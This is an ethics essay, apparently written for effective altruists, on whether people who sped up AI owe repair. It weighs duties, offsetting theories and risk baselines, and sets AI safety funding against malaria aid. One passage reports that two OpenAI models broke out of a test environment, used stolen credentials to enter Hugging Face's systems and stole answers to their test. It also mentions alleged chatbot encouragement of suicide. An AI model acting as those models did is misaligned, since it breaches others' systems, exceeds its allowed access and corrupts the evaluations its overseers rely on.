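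Collins thinks this duty has some force even when nobody listens. She compares the members of a collective to the attitudes of a person. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels real sympathy for Jim, who is enslaved, and this is to Huck's credit even when he acts against it. Likewise, it is to a company's credit if some of its engineers argue for caution and lose. But Jim needs Huck's help, and people at risk from AI need the company to be careful. An engineer who has repeatedly lost the same argument may do more good by spending that time on something else. Collins accepts that members must sometimes put doing good ahead of their duties to the group.

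### Four members of the community

Someone who became an effective altruist in 2024 and has never worked in AI had no part in what the movement did before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which people can share responsibility for the deeds of earlier generations if they identify with them and take pride in them. A newcomer who boasts about the lives the movement has saved should perhaps feel some embarrassment about its mistakes too. But taking pride in the movement's past doesn't make the newcomer a cause of those mistakes, and feeling embarrassed is much less than owing repair. Unlike a new foundation director, someone who joins a movement doesn't take charge of existing assets and obligations.

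A member who objected at the time has an even better defence. Joel Feinberg thinks members can be blamed for what their group did only if they share the fault, and the objector doesn't. But if she objected as an employee of Open Philanthropy and still works there, her job requires her to help the foundation pay what it owes, even though she isn't to blame. Similarly, citizens who voted against a war may have to pay taxes towards rebuilding what their country destroyed.

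The member who only gave to malaria charities is the hardest to connect with AI. Perhaps the movement grew partly because people admired donors like her, and some of the people it attracted later joined OpenAI. That link is weaker than the one between the supermarket's customers and the bankrupt shopkeepers. Feinberg allows for blame when a group's shared culture leads to harm, and effective altruists do encourage each other to work wherever they can have the most influence. But a person can share that aim and pursue it by funding mosquito nets, without harming anyone.

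A leader who urged others to take jobs at AI companies can owe something as an individual, whether or not communities can owe anything as groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gregory Mellema counts advising others to cause harm, and praising them when they do, as forms of complicity. If five engineers joined OpenAI only because of the leader's advice, the leader played a part in what all five did, though the engineers are still responsible for their own choices. The leader could reply that the advice was to join safety teams and that those teams made the companies safer. That defence is weaker if the leader kept giving the same advice after people moved from safety work to products.

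### What members have said

Effective altruists disagree about how much their movement should blame itself. One wrote that it was unclear whether the movement had done more good than harm, and that if it had done more harm, the reason was its effect on how soon powerful AI would arrive. The writer considered that effect far worse than the FTX scandal and thought members should be asking what went wrong and admitting fault. The writer was especially critical of people who had worked in 2020 on making AI more capable.

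In another online discussion, someone suggested that the people behind the OpenAI grant should no longer influence decisions about AI safety. A critic called this scapegoating and argued that hospitals and the aviation industry learn more from accidents when they investigate them without assigning blame. The critic thought a public apology would be more useful than excluding people, and asked why nobody was blaming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two early research groups that had helped to interest people in powerful AI. Another participant replied that blameless investigations work when a boss can order one, and that nobody had the authority to order one into influential people like Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

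Blaming everyone connected with a bad decision would discourage people from explaining how they made it. But if nobody can require an explanation, people may not give one even when they are promised they won't be blamed. A foundation can solve this problem for itself by commissioning and publishing an independent review, while a movement can only ask people to explain their decisions.

In 2026, another member worried that the community was becoming financially dependent on the companies it was supposed to watch. Effective altruism had encouraged people to work on AI, some of them had become rich at Anthropic, and their donations would soon fund groups that monitor AI companies. The writer stressed that nobody had planned this arrangement, although donors and grantmakers had chosen each step.

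### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory for harms of this kind, which many people help to cause and nobody plans. Her main example is the clothing industry. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which sent its orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, the contractor hired small factories, and some of these gave work to people in their homes. Each firm faced pressure to keep its prices down. Workers suffered terrible conditions, and much of the harm came from how the whole industry operated.

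Young thinks we should still blame and punish factory owners who break the law. She adds a second kind of responsibility, shared by everyone who takes part in the industry, including shoppers. It is mainly about preventing future harm and doesn't involve blame. People can meet it only by working with others to change the industry, for example by campaigning for better rules. Those with more power to change things have more responsibility. Even the workers have some, because they know the factories best and have the strongest interest in improving them.

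By analogy, everyone who takes part in the race to build AI would share responsibility for making it safer. That includes investors, chip makers, customers and governments, as well as effective altruists who encouraged people to join. The theory suits AI in that the danger is continuing and there is still time to reduce it. It suits AI less well in that Young designed it for cases where nobody can trace who caused what, and we know who founded Anthropic and who published the scaling laws. For these people, her theory adds to any duty of repair they already have.

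Spreading responsibility so widely can also make it too easy to avoid. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's theory plays down how much Americans were to blame, as a political group, for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. Nollkaemper describes a related worry that each person's part shrinks as more people share responsibility for something. A founder would prefer to hear that everyone who uses a chatbot is responsible for AI risk, because that makes the founder's own part smaller.

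Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that people whom an unjust system has favoured should bear more of the expense of repairing it. He is writing about slavery and colonialism, which he thinks built a world economy that still sends benefits to some people and hardship to others. In his view, reparation means rebuilding that system so that everyone has enough health, economic power and political influence to live as an equal, which a single payment from one group to another would not do.

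Táíwò goes beyond the general duty to build a just world by using history to decide who should pay for it. But working out how much of anyone's advantage came from injustice is difficult. It is hard to say, for example, how much of Finland's or Singapore's wealth depends on colonialism, and AI fortunes raise the same problem.

If we apply both theories to AI, they divide the burden quite differently from the contribution principle:

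| Person | Contribution principle | Young | Táíwò |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich founder who still runs an AI company | A large share | A large share, because of the founder's power | A large share, because of the founder's wealth |
| An early engineer who has retired and has no shares | A share for past work | A small share | A small share |
| A politician who could pass laws on AI | Little or none | A large share | Depends on what the politician has gained |
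| A malaria donor whose pension has grown with AI stocks | Almost none | A small share | A modest share |

Neither theory clearly favours AI safety over global aid. Most people in rich countries also take part in the trade and politics that keep other countries poor, so by Young's argument they are responsible for poverty too. She leaves open how to choose between injustices. Táíwò's theory might even favour aid, because he wants people in poor countries to have the health and power they have historically been denied, though any just future also depends on preventing a catastrophe.

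### Moving a community's money

Effective altruists do not hold their money in common, so the fact that some of them sped AI up does not mean the movement as a whole should move funds from global aid to AI safety. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have separate money, staff and boards, and many of GiveWell's donors have no connection with AI. Coefficient Giving also increasingly works with other donors, some of whom have joined it in funding work on lead poisoning. It would be wrong to use their contributions to make the repair that Coefficient Giving itself owes.

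Suppose a global health fund holds $100 million, including $20 million from people who helped speed up AI. If the whole fund moved to AI safety, the other donors would be paying $80 million towards a debt they don't owe. At $5,500 per life, about 18,000 people would also die whom nets could have saved. If the contributors to AI asked to move only their own $20 million, the other donors would have no complaint, although about 3,600 people would still die for lack of nets. A collective payment could also make the contributors to AI feel they had settled their debt when other donors had paid most of it.

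The donors could all agree to move the money. They might do so out of solidarity, because they think AI safety does more good per dollar, or because a large joint effort could achieve what scattered gifts can't. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who has worked on effective altruism, has argued that people who judge their own choices only by results can still recognise the case for collective action. These reasons for moving the money would apply even if no effective altruist had ever worked for OpenAI.

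Coefficient Giving's own money is different because most of it comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation was a partner in Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving renewed its support for global aid partly because it reassessed how much good GiveWell's recommendations do per dollar. That is the right test for a donor that owes no repair. If Coefficient Giving does owe repair, it could move some of this money to AI safety without using money from donors who had no part in the grant, but much of the loss would still fall on the families who would have received nets.

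## What counts as repair before the harm has happened

Someone who breaks a window can pay for it afterward, but after human extinction there would be nobody left to pay or be paid. Full compensation would be unaffordable even after a smaller catastrophe. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus that killed ten million people, compensation at $1 million per death would total $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading.

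So if contributors owe anything to the people who might die, they have to provide it in advance. Those people most need the catastrophe not to happen, so repair here has to mean prevention. But Daniel, the garden-centre owner, could fund the same prevention out of kindness. The third premise holds only if there is some reason to think that Ruth, in funding it, would be giving those people something she owes them.

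### The duty to deal with a danger you created

Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, offers such a reason. In *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, Abraham and Kendrick (2019) describe a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car. Under American law, the driver must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, while a bystander on the corner has no duty to act. They also quote a legal treatise's example of an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope, who may legally sit and smoke while a stranger drowns in front of him.

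The swimmer's legal position would be different if he had created the danger, even by accident. The American Law Institute summarises the law for judges in documents called Restatements. Under Section 39 of its third Restatement on physical and emotional harm, people whose earlier conduct has left others in continuing danger have "a duty to exercise reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm". The duty applies even if the conduct was not "tortious", meaning that nobody could have sued them for it.

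In a review for the law website Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the example of a driver whose car stalls in the road. The driver has to take reasonable steps to protect oncoming traffic, whether or not the breakdown was the driver's fault. In another of her examples, Mel lends his car to his neighbour Fielding, reasonably believing that it works. That evening Mel's wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish. If Mel keeps quiet and Fielding crashes the next day, Mel can be liable, although he did nothing wrong when he lent the car.

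Mel's case matters for contributors who could not have foreseen the danger. The researchers who first trained AI on human preferences in 2017 may owe nothing for publishing their method. But if they have since learned that it helped start a commercial race, they are in Mel's position on Friday evening and, by analogy, should do something about it now.

The rule covers only the kinds of harm that are characteristic of what the person did. If Bill takes Mike to a basketball game and Mike slips on the stairs, Bill has no duty under this rule to help him, because taking a friend to a game doesn't usually make people fall. The rule also requires only reasonable care. A stranded motorist may do best to stay put if the road is too dangerous to walk on. Similarly, a founder would not have to spend her last dollar on AI safety, and if no available grant would reduce the risk, she could wait for one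 that would.

The paper Engstrom reviewed, by Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal, found that 32 American jurisdictions had adopted the rule in section 39 of the Restatement, but that only courts in Texas and West Virginia cited it frequently. The rule is not controversial, though. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, warned courts that parts of the same chapter could expand liability too far, but they treated section 39 as familiar.

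Abraham and Kendrick think lawyers are wrong to treat duties like Mel's as exceptional. In their view, protecting people from a danger you created is part of the ordinary duty not to injure them, just as braking for a pedestrian is. A driver who brakes isn't being generous. If the analogy holds, neither is a founder who pays to reduce a risk she raised, but Daniel would be generous if he paid to reduce the same risk.

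### Preventing, compensating and helping someone else

Contributors could respond to what they did in several ways, not all of them preventive. John, Askell and Wilkinson sort offsets into four kinds in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot.

| Kind of offset | What Hiroki might do | What a contributor to AI might do |
|---|---|---|
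| Preventing the harm | Catch the brick before it lands | Fund safety research, or campaign for a slowdown |
| Compensating the victim | Pay Gemma's hospital bills and help her around the house | Pay workers who lost their jobs to the contributor's own models |
| Averting similar harm to others | Give to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Pay workers who lost their jobs to an unrelated company's models |
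| Doing unrelated good to others | Give to UNICEF | Buy malaria nets |

Safety research and slowdown campaigns count as prevention only if they reduce the risk, no matter how sincere their donors are.

It also matters whom the donation protects. John and colleagues argue that carbon offsets don't count as prevention, even though planting trees can remove as much carbon dioxide as a flight released. The weather is chaotic, so releasing gas over the Atlantic in May and capturing the same amount in the Congo Basin in June will change where storms and droughts happen decades later. Some people will die as a result and others will be saved, so the traveller has harmed one group and helped another.

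AI safety funding avoids this problem if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because Ruth's donation then protects the same people she endangered. It may not if the disaster is smaller. If her company's models helped one terrorist make a virus and her grant stopped a different terrorist on another continent, she would have prevented a similar harm to other people but done nothing for the victims of the first attack.

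John and colleagues doubt that helping other people can ever make a harmful act permissible. Suppose Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries and prevents at least as many deaths. The arson is still wrong. But if a donation could excuse some minor harm, it is hard to see why another donation couldn't excuse a very slightly worse one, and so on until some donation excuses the arson. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to say that at some point a negligible difference in seriousness determines whether a harm can be offset at all.

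Another of their cases is closer to AI because everyone in it faces the same risk. A mercenary called Carolina fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd about 30 seconds later. She then has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Nobody knows who will pick it up, so it lowers each person's risk of death by as much as her bullets raised it, but she has still acted wrongly.

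Once the bullets are in the air, Carolina would be behaving even worse if she kept the vest. Ruth is in a similar position. If it was wrong to speed up AI, her donations can't make it right, but she may still owe them now.

When nobody can prevent the harm or reach the victims, many people would think it more fitting for Hiroki to protect bricklayers than to give to UNICEF. John and colleagues doubt that similarity matters in itself. They suggest that people who have caused a certain kind of harm ought to show that they oppose it, so that others take it seriously and join them in acting against it. This gives Ruth a reason to prefer AI safety to nets, but only a modest one, because she could send the same message by making a speech.

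They also discuss an exception from the philosopher Victor Tadros. If two people have each wronged someone, and each could compensate the other's victim more efficiently, they may be required to swap duties. Ruth could then fulfill her duty of repair by buying nets, as long as somebody who owed repair to families at risk of malaria funded AI safety in her place. She would have to find that person first, so the exception is unlikely to help many founders.

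### Cleaning the river or stopping the neighbour

A donor may not deserve full credit for a donation even when it reduces the right risk. Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when an action that lowers a risk can make up for another that raises it. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* restates their cases, which involve a river with a town downstream. A boater, Alice, takes a trip that releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one extra cancer death in the town on average.

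In the simplest case, Alice also runs a machine that takes 100 units of the toxin out of the river. The townspeople are in no more danger than if she had stayed at home, so the trip seems permissible. Barry and Cullity compare the risk after everything Alice did with the risk if she had done none of it, which they call the Standard Baseline.

Suppose the townspeople had already paid Alice to remove 100 units. She removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 back. The river is no dirtier than before, but the town paid for a cleaner one. Barry and Cullity handle this with a Moralized Baseline, the risk the town would face if Alice had done only what she already owed. Against that baseline, she has added one expected death.

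In the next case, Alice's neighbour Ned is about to go boating, which would release 100 units. Alice pays him to stay home and takes her own boat out instead. By the Standard Baseline she has added nothing, because Ned would have released the same amount. Barry and Cullity still think she acts wrongly, so they add an Attributional Baseline, which leaves out both Ned's trip and everything Alice did. By that measure she has added one expected death, and she gets no credit for stopping him.

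Applied to AI by analogy, the Standard Baseline counts everything Ruth does. If she gives to safety research while her company goes on accelerating AI, her repair is the risk her gifts remove minus the new risk her company adds. The Moralized Baseline excludes work she already owed. If her company has promised a regulator that it will test every model before release, paying for those tests doesn't count as repair. The Attributional Baseline excludes paying a rival to slow down, or campaigning for a law that would slow only rivals. Excluding the campaign is appealing because such a law would also bring Ruth's company more customers.

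Berkey accepts the first two baselines but objects to the Attributional one. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin. Alice can remove 100 units for $100, and Ned will cancel his trip for $50. If she spends the whole $100 on removal, Ned also goes boating, and the river ends up with 1,000 + 100 + 100 − 100 = 1,100 units. If she pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on removing 50 units, it ends up with 1,000 + 100 − 50 = 1,050. The combination costs the same and leaves the town with 0.5 fewer expected deaths. Yet Barry and Cullity's view permits Alice to spend everything on removal and forbids the combination, which the townspeople would much prefer.

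Berkey objects to buying Ned off because Alice takes advantage of Ned's bad plan to get a cheaper excuse for her own trip. He proposes instead that Alice must spend at least what it would cost to remove her own toxin, and should spend it in whatever way makes the town safest. If no machine for removing the toxin exists, she shouldn't go boating.

Nobody can make companies forget a discovery about AI, such as the finding that larger models work better. On the strictest reading of Berkey's rule, some contributors should therefore never have started. For those who already have, the useful part of the rule is that they should pay a full price and then do whatever most reduces the risk, which might include slowing a rival.

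Ned also differs from many AI companies in that he was planning his trip before Alice did anything, whereas GPT-3 and ChatGPT led other companies to start racing. If Ned had bought his boat only after watching Alice enjoy hers, then by stopping him she would prevent some of the harm she caused, like a gun dealer who talks a customer out of shooting someone. A contributor who slows a rival that she set going deserves credit, and so does one whose safety research a rival adopts. If contributors got no credit for making other companies less dangerous, they would have almost no way to make repair.

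A campaign for a slowdown is easier to defend when the slowdown would also apply to the contributor's own company, because the contributor then can't profit from it at a rival's expense. Such a campaign may also be the only kind that would work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building AI in America increasingly believe that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

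Berkey's view also affects how much repair costs. He thinks carbon offsets are cheap largely because most people who ought to buy them don't, which leaves the cheapest ones for those who do. He concludes that buyers should pay what offsets would cost if everybody bought them. If the same is true of AI, Ruth can't work out what she owes from today's best safety grants, because fewer of those would be left if every contributor paid. Dickens's estimate of $0.87 for each dollar spent on a chatbot would then be too low. But it could instead be too high, because more money might train more researchers and make each later grant more effective.

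### Safety work that also speeds up AI

Alice's machine only cleans the river, but some safety research makes AI models more useful as well as safer. That research may make powerful AI arrive sooner and so add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

Suppose that each lost year adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, as assumed earlier, and that a new method would cut the risk by 0.1 of a point if it had no effect on timing. If the method brings powerful AI forward by two months, that adds about 0.17 of a point, so the method increases the risk overall. If it brings AI forward by one month, that adds about 0.08 of a point, so the method still repairs something, but only about a sixth of what its inventor might claim. The two effects would cancel out at a little over five weeks.

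Timing may matter more now than it did when reinforcement learning from human feedback was new. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the blog thezvi quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless. This person thinks a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents have since made the best alignment researchers so much faster that six more months might decide the outcome. If that is right, losing a month today does more damage than it did in 2018, and a new safety method has to achieve more to make up for it.

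Some people in the industry go further and think safety requires more powerful AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use stronger models to work out how to make later ones safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in September 2026. He also said it was risky to race towards models that build their own successors, and he favoured binding rules that might slow every company down.

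Pachocki could be right that future safety research needs stronger models, but that isn't enough to make capabilities work count as repair. If it were, nearly everyone who had sped up AI could say they had repaired the risk by speeding AI up further. To claim credit for repair, a contributor needs evidence that the added safety is worth more than the lost time.

Contributors can often avoid speeding AI up further by choosing different work. A company already has a reason to pay for methods that improve its products, so a donor who funds them may just be saving it money. It has less reason to pay for outside tests that could delay a release, or for ways to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreed slowdown. Both are less likely to speed AI up and more likely to need a donor.

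### Harms that have already happened

AI has also done harm that people can still be compensated for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI could reimburse Hugging Face for the cost of dealing with the break-in. Some lawsuits allege much worse harm, including that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves. If a court agrees, the company that made the chatbot can pay the family, though no amount would make up for the death.

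These cases are simple in one way, because it would obviously have been better if the harm had never happened. It is less clear what people owe when an activity is worth having but will still leave some people worse off. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He loses his left arm when a piece falls off an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be hurt.

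Endörfer's question comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of rules that allows it. Most contractualists want to allow flying, but they disagree about whether to judge a rule by people's prospects beforehand or by what will foreseeably happen to someone.

Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb. A rule could give $500,000 to everyone who gets hurt, or it could give 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk and nothing later. Both come to about $5 million, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Someone who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer one over the other. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost an arm, that he has already had his 50 cents.

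Endörfer argues that other people's general duty to help those in need may cover stopping Jeb's bleeding and driving him to hospital, but probably not an artificial arm or the income he will lose. Compensation would cover both, and Endörfer thinks Jeb should get it even if nobody wronged him by flying.

Job losses are a milder version of the same problem. A call-centre worker in Manila might earn $5,000 a year until her employer replaces her with an AI model. The model may greatly benefit customers in other countries, but she mostly loses by it. If Endörfer's argument extends to her, she has a claim on those who gained, even if selling the model was fine.

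It is more reasonable for an AI company, or the people who got rich from it, to pay a worker in the Philippines directly if her government can't tax the company's profits. Jubb argued that businesses often destroy jobs without owing anyone anything, as when a supermarket ruins small shops, and that the whole society should provide a safety net instead. But the supermarket pays taxes in the same country as the shopkeepers. If the profits from an AI model go to California, the government of the Philippines may have no way to tax them.

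A payment to the call-centre worker would be both compensation and global aid, but a donor who cared only about aid would probably choose someone poorer. On Coefficient Giving's scale, a dollar does about ten times as much good for someone who earns $500 a year as for someone who earns $5,000. The people with the best claims to compensation from AI companies will often have had jobs that AI could do, and few of the world's poorest people have had such jobs. Paying the worker would also do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, for which repair is owed separately.

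The kind of compensation Endörfer favours is impossible for extinction, because no one would be left to receive it. Contributors could in theory pay everyone in advance. If someone brought powerful AI forward by a month and so raised each person's chance of dying by about 0.08 of a percentage point, the fair price at $1 million per life would be about $830 per person, or nearly $7 trillion for eight billion people.

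Paying some of those people is feasible, which complicates the question of whether malaria nets count as repair. A child who sleeps under a net that Ruth bought is one of the eight billion people her company put at risk. If the net lowers the child's chance of dying by more than the company raised it, the child is safer overall, and the net is a kind of advance compensation rather than an unrelated good deed.

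So gifts other than AI safety funding, such as bed nets, could also count as repair. But nets compensate only the families who receive them, and the rest of the world's eight billion people get nothing. If a catastrophe came, telling those families that they had already received their nets would be as callous as telling Jeb that he had already received his 50 cents. Reducing the risk is better repair because it protects everyone from the danger itself.

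### Repair without money

Few contributors are rich enough to pay for much prevention, but many know things that outsiders don't, and passing on a warning can be a way to make repair. In the 1970s some doctors fitted patients with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers were known. Engstrom uses this case as an example of the legal rule that applied to Mel. A doctor who later learns of the danger must warn the patient, even if fitting the device was reasonable at the time.

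William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, seems to have felt something like this duty. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he describes imagining himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project who watches the bombing of Hiroshima knowing that he has "some small share of the responsibility". He hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned when it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Or he might have signed Leo Szilárd's petition, which asked President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but never reached him.

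Saunders had more success than Szilárd when he objected from inside OpenAI. The first draft of the company's policy for rating how dangerous its models were left open whether it would release a model with the worst rating. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such models unless it could first make them less dangerous, and OpenAI agreed. If the company keeps that promise, it may be a better repair than anything Saunders could have funded. He was still uneasy, because the chief executive could overrule the group that advised on safety.

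He resigned and had meant to leave quietly, but then learned that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI took steps to undo this after it became public. Agreements like these are especially harmful if contributors owe warnings, because they attach a large financial penalty to what is otherwise the easiest form of repair. A contributor who signs one and keeps the shares has in effect given up the ability to warn people in exchange for money.

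Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. As he left in September 2026, he announced that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions. Resigning ended his own contribution to the work, and it may also have made people take his warning more seriously, since he had given up a job to speak.

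The two colleagues who backed Coxon stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Their statements may have done as much good as Coxon's, because a company can dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than two people who run its safety research. So contributors can warn people without resigning, provided their employer lets them speak.

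Contributors made their largest joint appeal in July 2026, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in full. The signatories said there was a real risk that AI would soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control how fast AI advances once AI does much of the research itself. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

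The statement had 1,224 signatures a day after it came out, and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted includes Coxon, as well as Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jan Leike, whose earlier research helped speed up AI. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, added that he worried the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

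Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording far too mild. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing is small or very large, and who begin their joint statement by saying the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The number of signatures matters if the statement is meant to make a slowdown possible, because each company needs to know that people at the others want one too.

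Signing the statement is only a small form of repair by itself. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so their staff risked little by signing, and about a quarter of the early signatories signed anonymously. A month later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Signing will reduce the risk only if governments build the tools the signatories asked for and somebody uses them. Those with the most influence, such as Amodei, could also offer to let outsiders check how fast their companies are moving, or publish the conditions under which they would stop.

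An apology doesn't reduce the risk by itself either. It can still matter to people the contributor has wronged, who may want an admission whether or not any money is paid. It can also be useful if it includes an honest account of what went wrong. If a founder explained why she had expected her company to slow the race, and when she first had reason to doubt it, other worried researchers would have some evidence to consider before starting their own company.

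## Whether repair outranks doing more good

Even if Ruth owes repair, and a grant for AI safety would count as repair, the same money might save more lives if she spent it on mosquito nets. The fourth premise is that she should put repair first anyway, unless the nets would do a great deal more good. Philosophers have debated a very similar choice about climate change, in which someone who flies can either pay to offset the carbon dioxide or give the money to a charity that does far more good. They don't discuss AI, so their arguments apply to Ruth only by analogy.

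### Justice and goodness

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) divides moral duties into duties of goodness, which require us to make the world better, and duties of justice, which we owe to particular people who have a right that we fulfill them. The two can conflict. For example, a surgeon who killed a healthy visitor and used her organs to save five patients would save more lives but wrong the visitor.

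The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin thought that even the duty to do good is owed to the people we could help. In his view, if someone else can make better use of your horse, you do her an injustice by keeping it. Few people agree with him about that, but if he was right, families at risk of malaria might have as much right to Ruth's money as the people her company endangered.

Broome admits that offsetting is a poor way to improve the world. For a few hundred dollars, someone in a rich country can offset a year's emissions, which gives other people one or two more days of life in total. The same money could cure a person of tuberculosis and give them years or decades of life. Someone who only wanted to do good should therefore keep emitting and support a tuberculosis charity. Broome still thinks people should offset, because otherwise they harm others, who have a right not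 to be harmed.

He lists seven features that make the harm from emissions unjust, and most of them fit Ruth at least as well as they fit a frequent flyer. She acted rather than merely failing to help, the harm could be very serious, she knew about the danger, she has compensated nobody, she benefited, and she could have avoided it without much hardship. The remaining feature is that the harm is not reciprocal. Drivers in a traffic jam all delay each other, so none of them has much to complain about, whereas the rich harm the poor through climate change and suffer little in return. An AI catastrophe would kill Ruth as well, but of the people at risk, only her rivals in the race helped to endanger her.

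Broome sees offsetting as a way to avoid harming people, because someone who removes a tonne of carbon dioxide for every tonne she adds leaves the atmosphere as it was. Ruth can't quite say this, since if she funds safety research five years after her company sped up AI, everyone will already have lived with some extra risk. But until a catastrophe happens, she can still avoid killing anyone, so her donation is more like an offset than compensation for a victim's family.

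Broome also allows exceptions. He writes in his book on climate ethics that justice "most often wins" against goodness (quoted in Lawford-Smith 2016, *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*). He thinks a true altruist, who devotes everything she has to doing good, may have a good case for not offsetting, since she gains nothing from her emissions and the good she does is much greater than the harm. Anthropic's founders could not easily claim this exception, because the 20% of their shares that they haven't pledged was worth about $28 billion at the offer price.

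### What $6,000 can do

Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* compares offsetting a lifetime's emissions with giving the same money to a malaria charity. An average American causes about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in a lifetime, which a cheap offsetting charity can cancel for about $6,000. Offsetting them would add at most seven years of life in total, and perhaps only six months, spread among billions of people. A malaria charity could use the same $6,000 to save one or two children, most of whom would gain more than 57 years each. On these figures, the malaria charity does about 10 to 200 times as much good.

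Broome could accept all of this, since he already conceded that offsetting does little good. Stefánsson's more important objection is that offsetting doesn't do what justice requires either. Because the weather is chaotic, an offset usually helps different people from those the flight harmed, as John and colleagues also argued. If you break Abel's window, you can't make it up to him by mending Beatrice's bicycle, or by mending his car unless he asks for that instead.

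Stefánsson argues that nobody owes the atmosphere anything, because it is not a victim, though many people feel that if you damage it, you should fix it. If your flight causes a storm that injures Carlita, you owe something to her, and she gets nothing when your offset spares a stranger from a drought. On this view, offsetting has no special claim as repair and is a very inefficient way to do good.

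He accepts that there may be weaker reasons to offset, for example that offsetting may prevent the same type of harm as the flight caused. But he thinks the much greater good a malaria charity does outweighs them. He also describes an exception, in which you are about to go for a Sunday drive and your neighbour is about to drive the same route at the same speed in a similar car. If you pay him to stay at home, you may prevent exactly the harm that your own drive would otherwise have caused.

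### The lottery bag

Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, answer Stefánsson with a lottery that will harm one person. A bag contains a hundred balls, each with a different person's number on it, and the person whose number is drawn will be harmed. If you shake the bag just before the draw, there is a 99% chance that you change who gets hurt, but everyone still has a one-in-a-hundred chance, so you have made nobody's prospects worse.

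Barry and Cullity think that emitting can be like shaking the bag if you also pay to remove enough greenhouse gas at the right times. Some people may suffer a storm that would otherwise have missed them, but given what you could have known, nobody was more likely to suffer one. They make the same point about the boater who takes as much toxin out of a river as she puts in. They argue that we normally judge risky behaviour by what the person could have known. If you fire a gun in a crowded street, you are reckless even if an expert who knew the exact angle of the barrel could have told you that the bullet would miss.

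*Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) describes a response by Stefánsson and Willners that imagines drawing a ball from each of two bags. Each bag contains a ball for every person in the world and some blanks. The ball from one bag decides who will suffer a harm, and the ball from the other decides who will get a benefit. Drawing from both leaves the expected total harm unchanged, but if it affects anyone, it will almost certainly hurt one person and help another. Stefánsson and Willners think there is a strong moral reason not to draw.

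Elson disagrees, because everybody could reasonably accept a draw that doesn't increase their risk. He compares it to a game of musical chairs in a classroom where one of the air conditioners is about to explode, and the teacher doesn't know which. Whether the teacher stops the music now or in 30 seconds will change who gets hurt, but neither choice wrongs the student who does. It would be different if the teacher knew which unit would explode and told a particular student to sit under it. Elson adds that Broome no longer claims that people who offset their emissions harm nobody, and now holds a view closer to Elson's. Barry and Cullity also responded to the two-bag example in *Another Shake of the Bag* (2023), where they argue that their critics mistook the point of the original example.

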